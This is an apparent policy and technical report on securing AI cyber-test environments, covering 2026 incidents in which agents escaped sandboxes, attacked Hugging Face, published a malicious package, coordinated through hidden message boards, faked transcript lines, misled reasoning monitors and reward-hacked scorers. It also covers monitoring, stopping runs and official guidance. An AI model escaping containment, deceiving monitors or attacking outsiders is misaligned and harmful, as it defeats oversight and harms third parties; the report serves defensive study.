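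AISI had a similar case in a test it had accidentally made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. AISI published this account on 21 July, four days before the attacks on outsiders began in the test with the faulty prompt.

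In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including broken tasks, wrong settings and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Staff had been creating environments faster than the company could vet them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

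Anthropic says such defects contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. It deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks, and the results support this claim for tasks that reward cheating, but they do not isolate the effect of impossible tasks.

The evidence from OpenAI and AISI is more direct, but it is also inconclusive. A task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents work longest on the hardest tasks, so they may break the rules for reasons other than impossibility. Some of AISI's agents also overstepped when they had everything they needed. Removing unsolvable tasks should therefore reduce escape attempts, but it will not end them.

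Testers can check a task by running a known solution from start to finish in the finished environment and seeing whether the scorer accepts the answer. The solution must run with the same tools, time limit and network rules as the model. A solution that worked only on its author's computer may have depended on a package that the sandbox cannot download.

Anthropic asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable in principle. AISI now checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route. This is a better standard because it rules out tasks that can only be solved through an accidental shortcut.

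Testers cannot do this when no solution is known, for example when they ask a model to find new vulnerabilities. These tasks are valuable because they leave room to measure stronger models. Testers can still run them in small, closely watched batches, separate from the main test, and let the agent abandon them without penalty.

### What a clean set of trials proves

Suppose testers do 300 trial runs and none fails. If each run has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is 300 here. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

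```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last line works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which would mean 100 failures in a test of 10,000 runs.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
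| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials cannot confirm that. To be 95% confident that a test of 10,000 runs had less than a 5% chance of at least one failure, testers would need nearly 600,000 trials without a failure. No evaluator will run that many trials to prepare for a test of that length.

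At Irregular's upper limit of one incident in 10,000 simulations, testers who ran 300 trials and waited to see an attack would miss the danger 97% of the time. But a probe could have found the open connection on the first attempt. Testers therefore learn much more by checking for the conditions that make harm possible than by counting runs without harm.

Even the 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials resemble the real runs, and several differences can make it unreliable:

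- **The model.** AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, so clean trials with one model do not set a bound for another, even a weaker one.
- **The task.** Trials on easy tasks that agents can finish give them little reason to look for a way out.
- **The length.** Short trials could miss incidents like Irregular's, which usually came late in a run.
- **Contact between runs.** A set of isolated trials gives no bound for runs that can share information.

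Changing the environment also restarts the count of clean trials. If testers find a failure on trial 200 and repair it, the 199 clean trials before it no longer count, because they were run in the environment as it was before the repair.

### Repeating the checks

OpenAI concluded from its incident that security guarantees need to be checked repeatedly because environments change quickly. A gap can come from human error, several unrelated changes over days or weeks, or an engineer who does not realise that a change affects security. OpenAI wants its AI agents to keep trying to break the most important guarantees, such as the rule that a high-risk workload has no route to the internet.

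OpenAI is building tools that use its models to regularly test its research environments. The tools will look for flaws in software, supporting services and settings, since a model may need to combine all three to escape. OpenAI began with its existing red-teaming processes and is moving towards more autonomous, continuous testing. It is also adding automatic probes that regularly check whether controls work.

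OpenAI announced this plan in August, and on 20 September an agent in training still got out through DNS. The escape shows how long a gap can remain open while a company is actively looking for one, though it does not discredit the plan. The testing agents also need containment of their own, because they are capable attackers instructed to break OpenAI's defences.

Smaller evaluators cannot run a permanent red team, but they can automatically repeat the checks that take few resources and save the more demanding ones for significant changes. AISI plans to repeat its platform exercise as models change.

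### A record for every run

Checks will miss some faults, so evaluators also need to be able to work out later which runs a fault affected. The SC Media commentary gives the example of an evaluator that discovers a misconfigured harness three months after a test. The evaluator could tell a customer whether their runs had used that harness only if it had kept adequate records at the time. The run record that the commentary recommends would also show whether the run shared infrastructure with other customers and what evidence the evaluator kept.

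The record has to describe the network policy that applied during the test. If Irregular's harness had copied "no internet" from a description of the test, the record would have repeated the mistake. Storing the probe's results avoids this, and storing a digest of each configuration file lets staff find every run that used that file.

In 2026, Anthropic had to search its old records twice, partly to work out where its models could have got online. If it had recorded a probe result with each run, it could have searched for the runs with an open connection and read those first.

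The commentary also proposes two contract terms. An evaluator would have to notify customers of a serious defect in any system used in their tests, even if the defect was found during another customer's test. Customers could also ask the evaluator to check their past runs for the faulty configuration. Both terms seem reasonable, particularly for smaller customers. Irregular's exercise affected several developers, and each had to find out whether its own models were involved.

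### Configuration management and penetration testing

The configuration management (CM) controls in NIST's SP 800-53 cover keeping a system's settings known and approved. CM-2 requires a documented baseline configuration, CM-3 requires control over changes to it, and CM-4 requires staff to analyse how a change might affect security before they make it. Evaluators could adopt all three unchanged. The CM-4 analysis would also be a good point to check whether a new connection creates an indirect path to the internet through another system.

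The CM controls mainly describe the approved state of a long-lived system, but a test environment may exist for only a few hours, in thousands of slightly different copies. Evaluators therefore need a record of each run as well as a baseline. An optional addition to CM-2 calls for a separate baseline for development and test environments, but NIST does not include it in any of its standard sets of controls.

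CA-8 requires an organisation to run penetration tests on the systems it chooses, as often as it chooses. Only the control set for high-impact systems includes CA-8, so a sandbox rated as low-impact would be exempt.

Many companies schedule penetration tests at fixed intervals. The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, requires one at least every 12 months and after any significant change. Testing after changes suits model testing better, because a new model is a significant change even when the environment stays the same. After OpenAI repaired its package store in July, agents were online again within two days, so a yearly test would have been little use.

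Ordinary penetration tests also concentrate on the client's systems. They rarely target the laboratory the tester works from, because the client is paying to learn about its own weaknesses and trusts the tester. In a capability test, the attacker in the laboratory is an untrusted AI model, so the laboratory needs a penetration test before the model gets its task.

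## Monitoring, stopping a run and responding to incidents

On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an OpenAI security tool flagged agents in the same test, ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, the tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

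Noticing that a run has gone wrong helps only if someone is then willing to end it.

### What monitors can watch

The model's text is the easiest thing to watch because the harness already handles all of it. Many models write out their reasoning, and this "chain of thought" often reveals a plan before the model carries it out. For example, OpenAI's agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to fool the automated scorer. Runs are too long for people to read, so testers typically have another model review the reasoning and tool calls, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

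A model's reasoning can mislead the reviewer, though. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its four incidents, those that read the model's reasoning after a run missed the case in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. Mythos 5 had said its surroundings were simulated so many times that the monitor accepted the claim. A second monitor given only the actions and their results might do better, because separate copies of Mythos 5 given those results without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to recognise a real system.

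AISI's tests of unreleased models also indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Training can remove them, because a model that gets less reward when its reasoning looks bad may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Anthropic tries to avoid training on reasoning for this reason, but found that misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so.

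Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now also uses classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the order of events. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This monitoring depends less on what a model writes, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

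Host monitoring uses sensors on the machine that runs the sandbox to record new programs, changes in permissions and attempts to reach protected files, whatever the model writes. When an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July, such a sensor could have detected the takeover. The sensor has to run outside any system the agent might take over, because code with full control of a machine can switch off the sensors on it.

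OpenAI is adding host sensors and tripwires. A tripwire might be a fake password that no task requires, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. In a cyber test, testers have to place tripwires outside the target, because the agent is supposed to steal the passwords it finds inside.

Network monitoring records where traffic goes and how much there is, and this is how AISI caught its agents. One agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI, it did this to get around GitHub's restrictions, since GitHub hosts the project it was attacking. Without those restrictions, the agent's traffic might have looked like ordinary web use, so AISI was partly lucky.

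Blocked connections are also useful evidence, because legitimate code in an offline test has almost no reason to contact the internet. A single one is enough to justify reading the transcript. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's first attempt to get online from the virtual machine it had taken over, but the company's timeline lists no alert for that day.

All these records need to go somewhere the agent cannot reach. The simplest option is to store them under a separate account where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. NIST's SP 800-53 requires organisations to protect audit records from tampering (control AU-9). An optional addition to this control calls for keeping the records on a physically separate system, but NIST includes it only in the baseline for high-impact systems.

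A securely stored log can still contain false records. OpenAI's agents, for example, put faked records into their own transcripts. The harness should therefore sign the lines it writes, so that text printed by the agent's code cannot be mistaken for them. Investigators can also compare transcripts with host sensor records. If a transcript contains a command that the sensors never recorded, something is wrong with one of the two.

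A year before these incidents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explained that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. It recommends that developers keep this material and provide it on request.

### Reviewing afterwards and blocking beforehand

Reviewing transcripts after a run is cheap and can be thorough because nobody is waiting for the result, but it cannot undo what the model did. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers read one transcript in ten, the chance that their sample includes any of the six harmful runs Anthropic found in July is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, and they would still have to recognise the harm.

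Live monitoring can alert staff while the run continues, or it can block an action before it happens. To block actions, the harness holds each tool call until it passes a check. Anthropic's new classifier works this way. It looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. If the classifier flags a call, the call never runs, the task ends and a person gets an alert.

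The speed of an alert matters because some harm happens quickly. Fifteen systems ran Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour, so an alert that reached a person after half an hour would probably have come too late for some of them. Anthropic reports that its live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. This is good evidence that they would stop a repeat, but weaker evidence that they would stop new kinds of behaviour, because Anthropic built them after it knew what had gone wrong.

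False alarms make cyber tests difficult to monitor. Anthropic also tried the classifiers that protect its released models. They triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, so they would have stopped the test along with the attacks.

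Anthropic has another classifier that reviews risky actions in its coding product. Anthropic tried it on three incidents and found that it would have stopped two, but it mostly failed to block the internal research model. Anthropic uses neither kind of classifier in cyber evaluations because they flag too much.

If every flag ends the run, even a very accurate classifier can wrongly stop many long runs. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and a run has 1,800 actions, about as many as Opus 4.7 directed at its intended target in one run. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 83%. To keep that chance below 5%, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 35,000 harmless actions.

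Automatic blocking is therefore best kept for events that are never legitimate in the test being run. In an offline test, for example, any connection to an outside address can be blocked without determining whether an attack is permitted. Monitors that have to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones can alert a person while the run continues.

Testers also have to decide what to tell an agent when they block an action. When the classifier in Anthropic's coding product blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another, which helps someone who is fixing software. In a cyber test, the same feedback would teach a persistent attacker where the limits are, so ending the task is safer. During training, a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid creating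 that incentive.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor, which may be a model or a set of rules, has to be given the scope of the exercise and should end any run that goes outside it. AISI had similar live monitoring in place by 1 October, meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions during an evaluation.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

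The table compares detection at the three organisations that have published the most detail. OpenAI has two rows because it missed the Hugging Face attack after catching an earlier one.

| Case | First activity | First alert | Containment | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, package store | 26 June, when agents gained administrator rights | 27 June; another on 5 July | Store taken offline on 5 July, but agents were online again on 8 July | OpenAI's security monitoring |
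| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Online on 8 July; break-in from 11 July | 19 July, for activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by 20 July | Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July |
| Anthropic, tests at Irregular | January; April for the three cases found first | None; a review of old transcripts began on 23 July | All cyber tests stopped on 23 July, after the harmful runs had ended | Anthropic, from its transcripts |
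| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Within about an hour of the alert | AISI's security team, from network traffic |

AISI's response was the fastest. The evaluation team began reading transcripts within minutes of the alert and found the malicious code change an agent had proposed to a public project. AISI then stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. The response took an hour, which is impressive, but the agents had already been active for three days. AISI acknowledges its alert came from general security monitoring, and that a monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

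Anthropic had no alert. When it reviewed transcripts in July, it found three incidents within a day. It found the January incident only in August, about seven months later.

OpenAI's record is the most troubling because its tools worked, but the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. On 5 July, after the package store had failed, an alert led responders to an unauthorised account and to add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that someone had administrator-level control, took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at that time about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Eight days earlier, however, other responders had linked the June alert to a message board.

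On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests concerning identities and permissions. Much of that day's damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure happened after this. Agents read the company's stored secrets at 14:43, took over the machine hosting the package store at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

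Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have wrongly lumped these incidents together, because different protections failed in each. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment good science but said that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

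Martin's criticism fits AISI and Irregular's tests, where live monitoring would probably have shortened the incidents. It only partly fits OpenAI, which had a gap because it focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding rather than research. But OpenAI's security tools raised two alerts before the attack on Hugging Face, and staff let the test continue after one and restarted it two days after the other. Staff had no clear rule for acting on alerts, so extra monitoring would have sent them more alerts without telling them how to respond.

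### OpenAI's half-hour rules

OpenAI has since written such a rule. An alert system connected to its monitors is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

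The second half of the rule matters more, because a run now continues only if someone shows that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it. If this rule had covered the alert of 19 July, and notice and investigation had each taken the full half hour, staff would have paused the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

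OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly for days, but it is OpenAI's own and was made with hindsight about what to look for. A page is also useful only if it leads to a decision, and the June alert led to no change in the 14 days before the break-in.

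According to Help Net Security, the requirement covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The requirement does not cover less capable models, although a good harness can make up for some of the difference in capability.

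An hour is still a long time when the attacker is software. The relay that OpenAI's agents set up in May was in use within five minutes. The half-hour rules can limit a long campaign like the one against Hugging Face, but only automatic blocking can prevent the first harmful act. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not answer quickly. That would be a sensible default, because stopping by mistake would only lose a run.

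False alarms could weaken the rule over time. Suppose a test has 10,000 runs, one of them harmful, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would get about 100 false alerts and at most one real one. At half an hour each, the false alerts would take 50 hours to review. After dozens of them, people would expect the next one to be false too, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with its training environments. Requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having someone else recheck a few of them would help maintain the standard of review.

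### Stopping runs and restricting the model

Ending one run is easy, since the harness only has to stop passing on tool calls. In an incident, other runs may share the same fault, storage or goal, so responders need to be able to stop every run of one type at once. OpenAI is building a tool that finds and halts evaluations by workload, agent or task. In July, OpenAI had to do more of this by hand. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and then changed the system so that the evaluation could not start. Blocking new starts is easy to forget when a queue keeps launching runs.

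Killing a sandbox can destroy evidence. Where the platform allows it, responders can first cut the network connection and freeze the virtual machine, which stops the agent but preserves the contents of memory. They should then revoke the run's credentials, because a stolen credential still works after the run has ended.

Agents may also leave behind things that stopping a run does not remove. In the first hours of 20 July, besides removing the administrator accounts, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages. Agents can leave things on other organisations' systems too. They had left a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new instructions every five seconds, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had posted. PyPI's own security systems, not Anthropic,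 removed Mythos 5's malicious package.

If the behaviour comes from the model, stopping one evaluation is not enough, because staff may be using the same model elsewhere. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved and had locked down their weights. On 25 July it also stopped training and running models derived from the one most involved. On 29 July it found and shut down another, little-used version. A developer that keeps a list of its models, their copies and their descendants could do this in hours.

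When another organisation runs the test, the developer can usually still stop every run by withdrawing the evaluator's access, because the model runs on the developer's servers. This does not work for an open model like Kimi K3, which an evaluator can run on its own machines. The two organisations also need to have exchanged contacts who will answer at night.

Testers should rehearse these steps, because a stop procedure that nobody has tried may fail when it is needed. They could start a harmless test at full scale, have someone raise a false alarm, and measure the time until no run is active and no credential works.

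### Telling the people affected

The speed of notification varied. Anthropic says it identified its first three incidents on 24 July and on 27 July told Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, as it could not reach the third at first. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. By September it had notified everyone affected by all four incidents. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report, and GitHub helped notify the users the model had contacted.

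On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI first contacted the company about the intrusion, asking as a customer whether its own data had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. After comparing notes, both companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same attack.

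OpenAI has since sent notices to more than 100 organisations. The number reflects how widely its agents had acted, but the notices cover lesser effects on other people's systems as well as break-ins. Much of this notification was voluntary. Such notices are most useful when they come early. They should give the dates, the addresses and accounts the agent used, what it read or changed, and which credentials to replace, since the recipient may have noticed nothing.

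Such conversations are easier with a human penetration tester. NIST's testing guide says teams should agree on how staff will tell the testers' machines from others. Defenders who see suspicious traffic can call a contact and ask whether it belongs to the test, but Hugging Face had nobody to call. Evaluators that allow internet access could send all their traffic through a few fixed addresses and publish a contact for them. This would help with honest mistakes, but traffic that an agent sent through Tor or a stranger's server would not come from those addresses.

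Tests can also reveal flaws in software that other people use. OpenAI reported the first flaw in the package store, a commercial product, to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July, the day after responders discovered the compromise. Agents had been exploiting the flaw since 26 June, ten days before JFrog learned of it. OpenAI later reported the other flaws the agents had used and helped JFrog reproduce them and check the patches.

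### What incident response standards offer

SP 800-61 is NIST's guide to handling security incidents. The 2012 edition, which NIST replaced in 2025, divides the work into preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. An AI developer can use these steps unchanged. The edition also has a warning that fits the June alert. Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue so that they can gather evidence, but the organisation may be liable if the intruder then uses its systems to attack others.

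The guide's method of setting priorities fits model tests less well. It rates an incident by its effect on the organisation's services, its effect on information, and how hard it is to recover. An agent's port sweep inside a test environment on 27 June would have scored low on all three. No customer had lost service, and the data was fictional. A better rating for model tests would include how far the agent could get next and whether it had already crossed a boundary.

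SP 800-61 is also written mostly for the victim of an attack, who wants to know who is attacking and how to get them out. The 2012 edition mentions that an outsider may complain of an attack by one of the organisation's users, but only as a minor case. This is the main case for a developer, whose most urgent task may be to find out whom its agents have attacked, with the evidence partly on other people's machines.

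The control team in a TIBER-EU test is the closest thing to a stop control. Its leader can order a halt at any time if the test risks causing damage, and the team can keep the defenders from treating the exercise as a real crisis. Model evaluators could similarly name one person who knows the whole test, has authority to stop it and is not trying to get a good result.

A TIBER-EU halt works because professional testers obey it, but an AI agent may not, so an evaluator needs a technical stop that works without the agent's cooperation. When a bank traces an alert to a test, this is usually reassuring because the attackers are known and under contract. OpenAI's responders also traced the June alert to a test, but this should have made them more concerned because the attacker was an untrusted model.

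In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a finder reports a flaw to the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and they publish the flaw once users can protect themselves. ISO/IEC 29147 gives vendors guidance on receiving such reports and publishing advisories. OpenAI's dealings with JFrog followed this pattern, which worked reasonably well.

The process is designed for flaws that the finder has kept private, but OpenAI's agents had shared their techniques on a message board and used them. An evaluator should tell the vendor if a flaw is already in use, because that normally justifies a faster fix. It should also restrict access to the transcripts, which contain working attacks. Evaluators that ask models to look for new flaws should arrange in advance who will check and report any they find.

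### Misbehaviour that is neither a breach nor a software fault

Some of the most important events in 2026 had no obvious place in these procedures. When OpenAI's agents started using the shared login in May to leave each other notes, a security team could reasonably have said that nobody had broken in, and JFrog would have had nothing to patch. Similarly, when Mythos 5 tried to pressure a software maintainer with invented identities, it broke GitHub's terms of service but did not need to exploit a fault in any computer.

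OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. The plan will define which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to bypass a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. It will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. An event like the notes in May would then count as an incident even though no system had failed.

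Software practices for disclosing vulnerabilities apply only partly to AI models. An evaluator that finds a dangerous tendency in a model can report it privately to the developer, just as with a software flaw, but the developer cannot fix it with a small, testable patch. Retraining may reduce the behaviour without removing it, and may change other behaviours. Several products may also depend on the model, and the developer cannot recall copies of an open model.

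After an ordinary intrusion, investigators copy the disks and may then wipe the machines, but after a model incident they also need the exact version of the model, so that they can rerun it from points in the transcript and see what changes its behaviour. Anthropic's analysis depended on such reruns. OpenAI moved the affected models into restricted storage and removed the other available copies, which limits the danger but still lets researchers study the models.

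Deciding when such an incident is over may be the hardest part of responding to it. Under SP 800-61, responders remove the intruder, repair the weakness and restore the system. OpenAI had done much of that by 6 July, yet its agents had a new message board within two days. A developer therefore also has to test whether the model would repeat the behaviour, as Anthropic has started to do using simulated versions of the incidents.

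## Official guidance, law and outside checks

The Australian agency ASD issued *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance is voluntary, although a government department could require a supplier to follow it by contract. ASD wrote it mainly for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests of AI models. It applies where a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and where testers have reduced its safeguards to see everything it can do. It does not cover production systems.

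ASD's main advice fits the failures of 2026 closely:

| Control | What ASD advises | A 2026 failure it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Work out how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access | OpenAI's package store, which had a route to the internet |
| Credentials | Limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke | The login that many OpenAI workloads shared |
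| Stopping | Test the emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems | The five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and the first stopped runs |
| Prompts and safeguards | Do not rely on these alone | Agents that recognised a target as out of scope and attacked it anyway |
| Learning | Fix vulnerabilities and apply lessons from incidents | OpenAI's repaired store, which agents got through again within two days |

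ASD's guidance also covers governance, monitoring, incident response and human oversight. Most of this was ordinary security advice long before 2026, but it is new for a national security agency to treat the test environment as a risk separate from the resulting product.

### Ten voluntary practices from American agencies

Four weeks earlier, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had published a more detailed document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA is the US agency responsible for the cyber security of civilian government and critical infrastructure. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

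The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set. The source of a control incident is an AI system, unlike an ordinary cyber security incident, in which a computer system is the target. The definition covers events that fit no earlier category, such as the notes that OpenAI's agents left each other in May, which got around an implicit rule that each should work alone. The agencies also have a category for near misses, which would include the model's failed attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

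The first practice covers technical controls. The agencies advise operators to use disposable infrastructure where possible, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. Operators should look especially hard for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Leaving a package store with a live connection behind a sandbox goes against that advice.

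Under another item, operators should test their controls with people and AI systems, but should use AI systems only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. This condition limits AI-driven testing, which several developers now favour. OpenAI's plan to have agents attack its research environments continuously would meet the condition only if the attacking agents are well contained.

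National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later practices. Three of them would have changed what happened in 2026:

- After an incident, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June.
- Investigators should have people verify key facts, and should cross-check findings with models from a different family. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part.
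- Before restarting, operators should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July with a repaired store, and agents were online the next day.

Senior leaders also have to be satisfied with the risk before a test starts, although one assessment can cover several runs. This is practical, but a team could reuse an assessment after the model or the network has changed.

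The most pointed criticism comes from an executive at the security company Mitiga, who argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document overlooks the organisations that agents attack. None of the victims in the 2026 incidents was training or evaluating an agent when it was attacked, so none is in the document's main audience. He also objects that the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

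The first objection is partly right. The agencies tell operators to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them, but they don't advise victims on how to notice an agent or whom to call. The second objection seems weaker, because an attack by an outsider who hijacks an agent is already an ordinary security incident.

National Law Review expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That is a lawyer's prediction, but negligence cases do depend on what a careful company would have done, and a government list is an obvious place for a court to look. Voluntary guidance can therefore acquire some legal force without a new law.

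### Work towards formal standards

AISI announced its own programme on 12 October. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, the British prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) explains how the institute will contribute. It argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI plans to help developers and others establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but says it is not trying to mandate requirements.

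AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Governments can block access even when companies are willing to give it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models, and that AISI has since resumed testing models such as Gemini 4 Argon.

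AISI has another kind of influence, because many evaluators use its free Inspect framework. Safer default settings in Inspect might change more tests than a published guideline would, since a team would have to deliberately weaken them. The dispute over who misconfigured the Kimi K3 test suggests that safer defaults would be worth adding.

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings on 2 November, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its incident response guide, SP 800-61. One part would cover cyber security incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST may also revise its guidance on log management.

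About two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the participants warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond. NIST also plans to convene Task Group 8, in which developers and evaluators of highly capable agents will discuss monitoring and containment. The October practices are NIST's most specific guidance on test environments so far.

The Frontier Model Forum has concentrated on sharing information among its members, who agreed in 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange meant to help everyone learn, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body.

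Both would have been useful in July to the developers that had shared Irregular's exercise.

### Most guides explain how to attack a model

There is little guidance on test environments, and it is recent. Far more guidance explains how to red-team a model or a product built on one. A typical example is *AI security testing* from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws. Its general method has eight steps, which run from defining objectives and understanding the system, through designing and carrying out attacks, to retesting fixes. None of the steps covers keeping outsiders away from the test.

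OWASP discusses infrastructure, credentials and logs as parts of the product that testers should attack. For example, it advises testers to check whether an agent can suppress or alter its own logs. An evaluator could usefully adapt this check to its own laboratory, but would have to work out how.

Some of OWASP's advice would be dangerous in a capability test. OWASP tells testers to use the same tools, permissions and configuration as in production. That makes sense when testing whether a customer service agent can be tricked, because results from a different configuration would be misleading. But a tester who followed the same rule with an exploit-writing model would give the model a live network connection.

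NIST's older AI guidance has the same emphasis. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) recommends red-teaming to test how well a system resists attacks such as prompt injection and whether people could use it to attack others, but it has far less guidance on where the red-teaming should happen. The October practices are an exception, so the complaint that official bodies explain only the attack is now out of date for NIST, though still fair for most published guides.

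The NCSC's interim advice, dated 20 August, is closer to the subject. It is for organisations that build or operate agents, and recommends robust sandboxes, network rules that deny connections by default and a separate identity for each agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC will replace it with formal guidance.

Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that operators whose agents contact other people's systems should make it as easy as possible for others to identify where the activity comes from, a practice that would have helped Hugging Face.

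### What binds an outside evaluator

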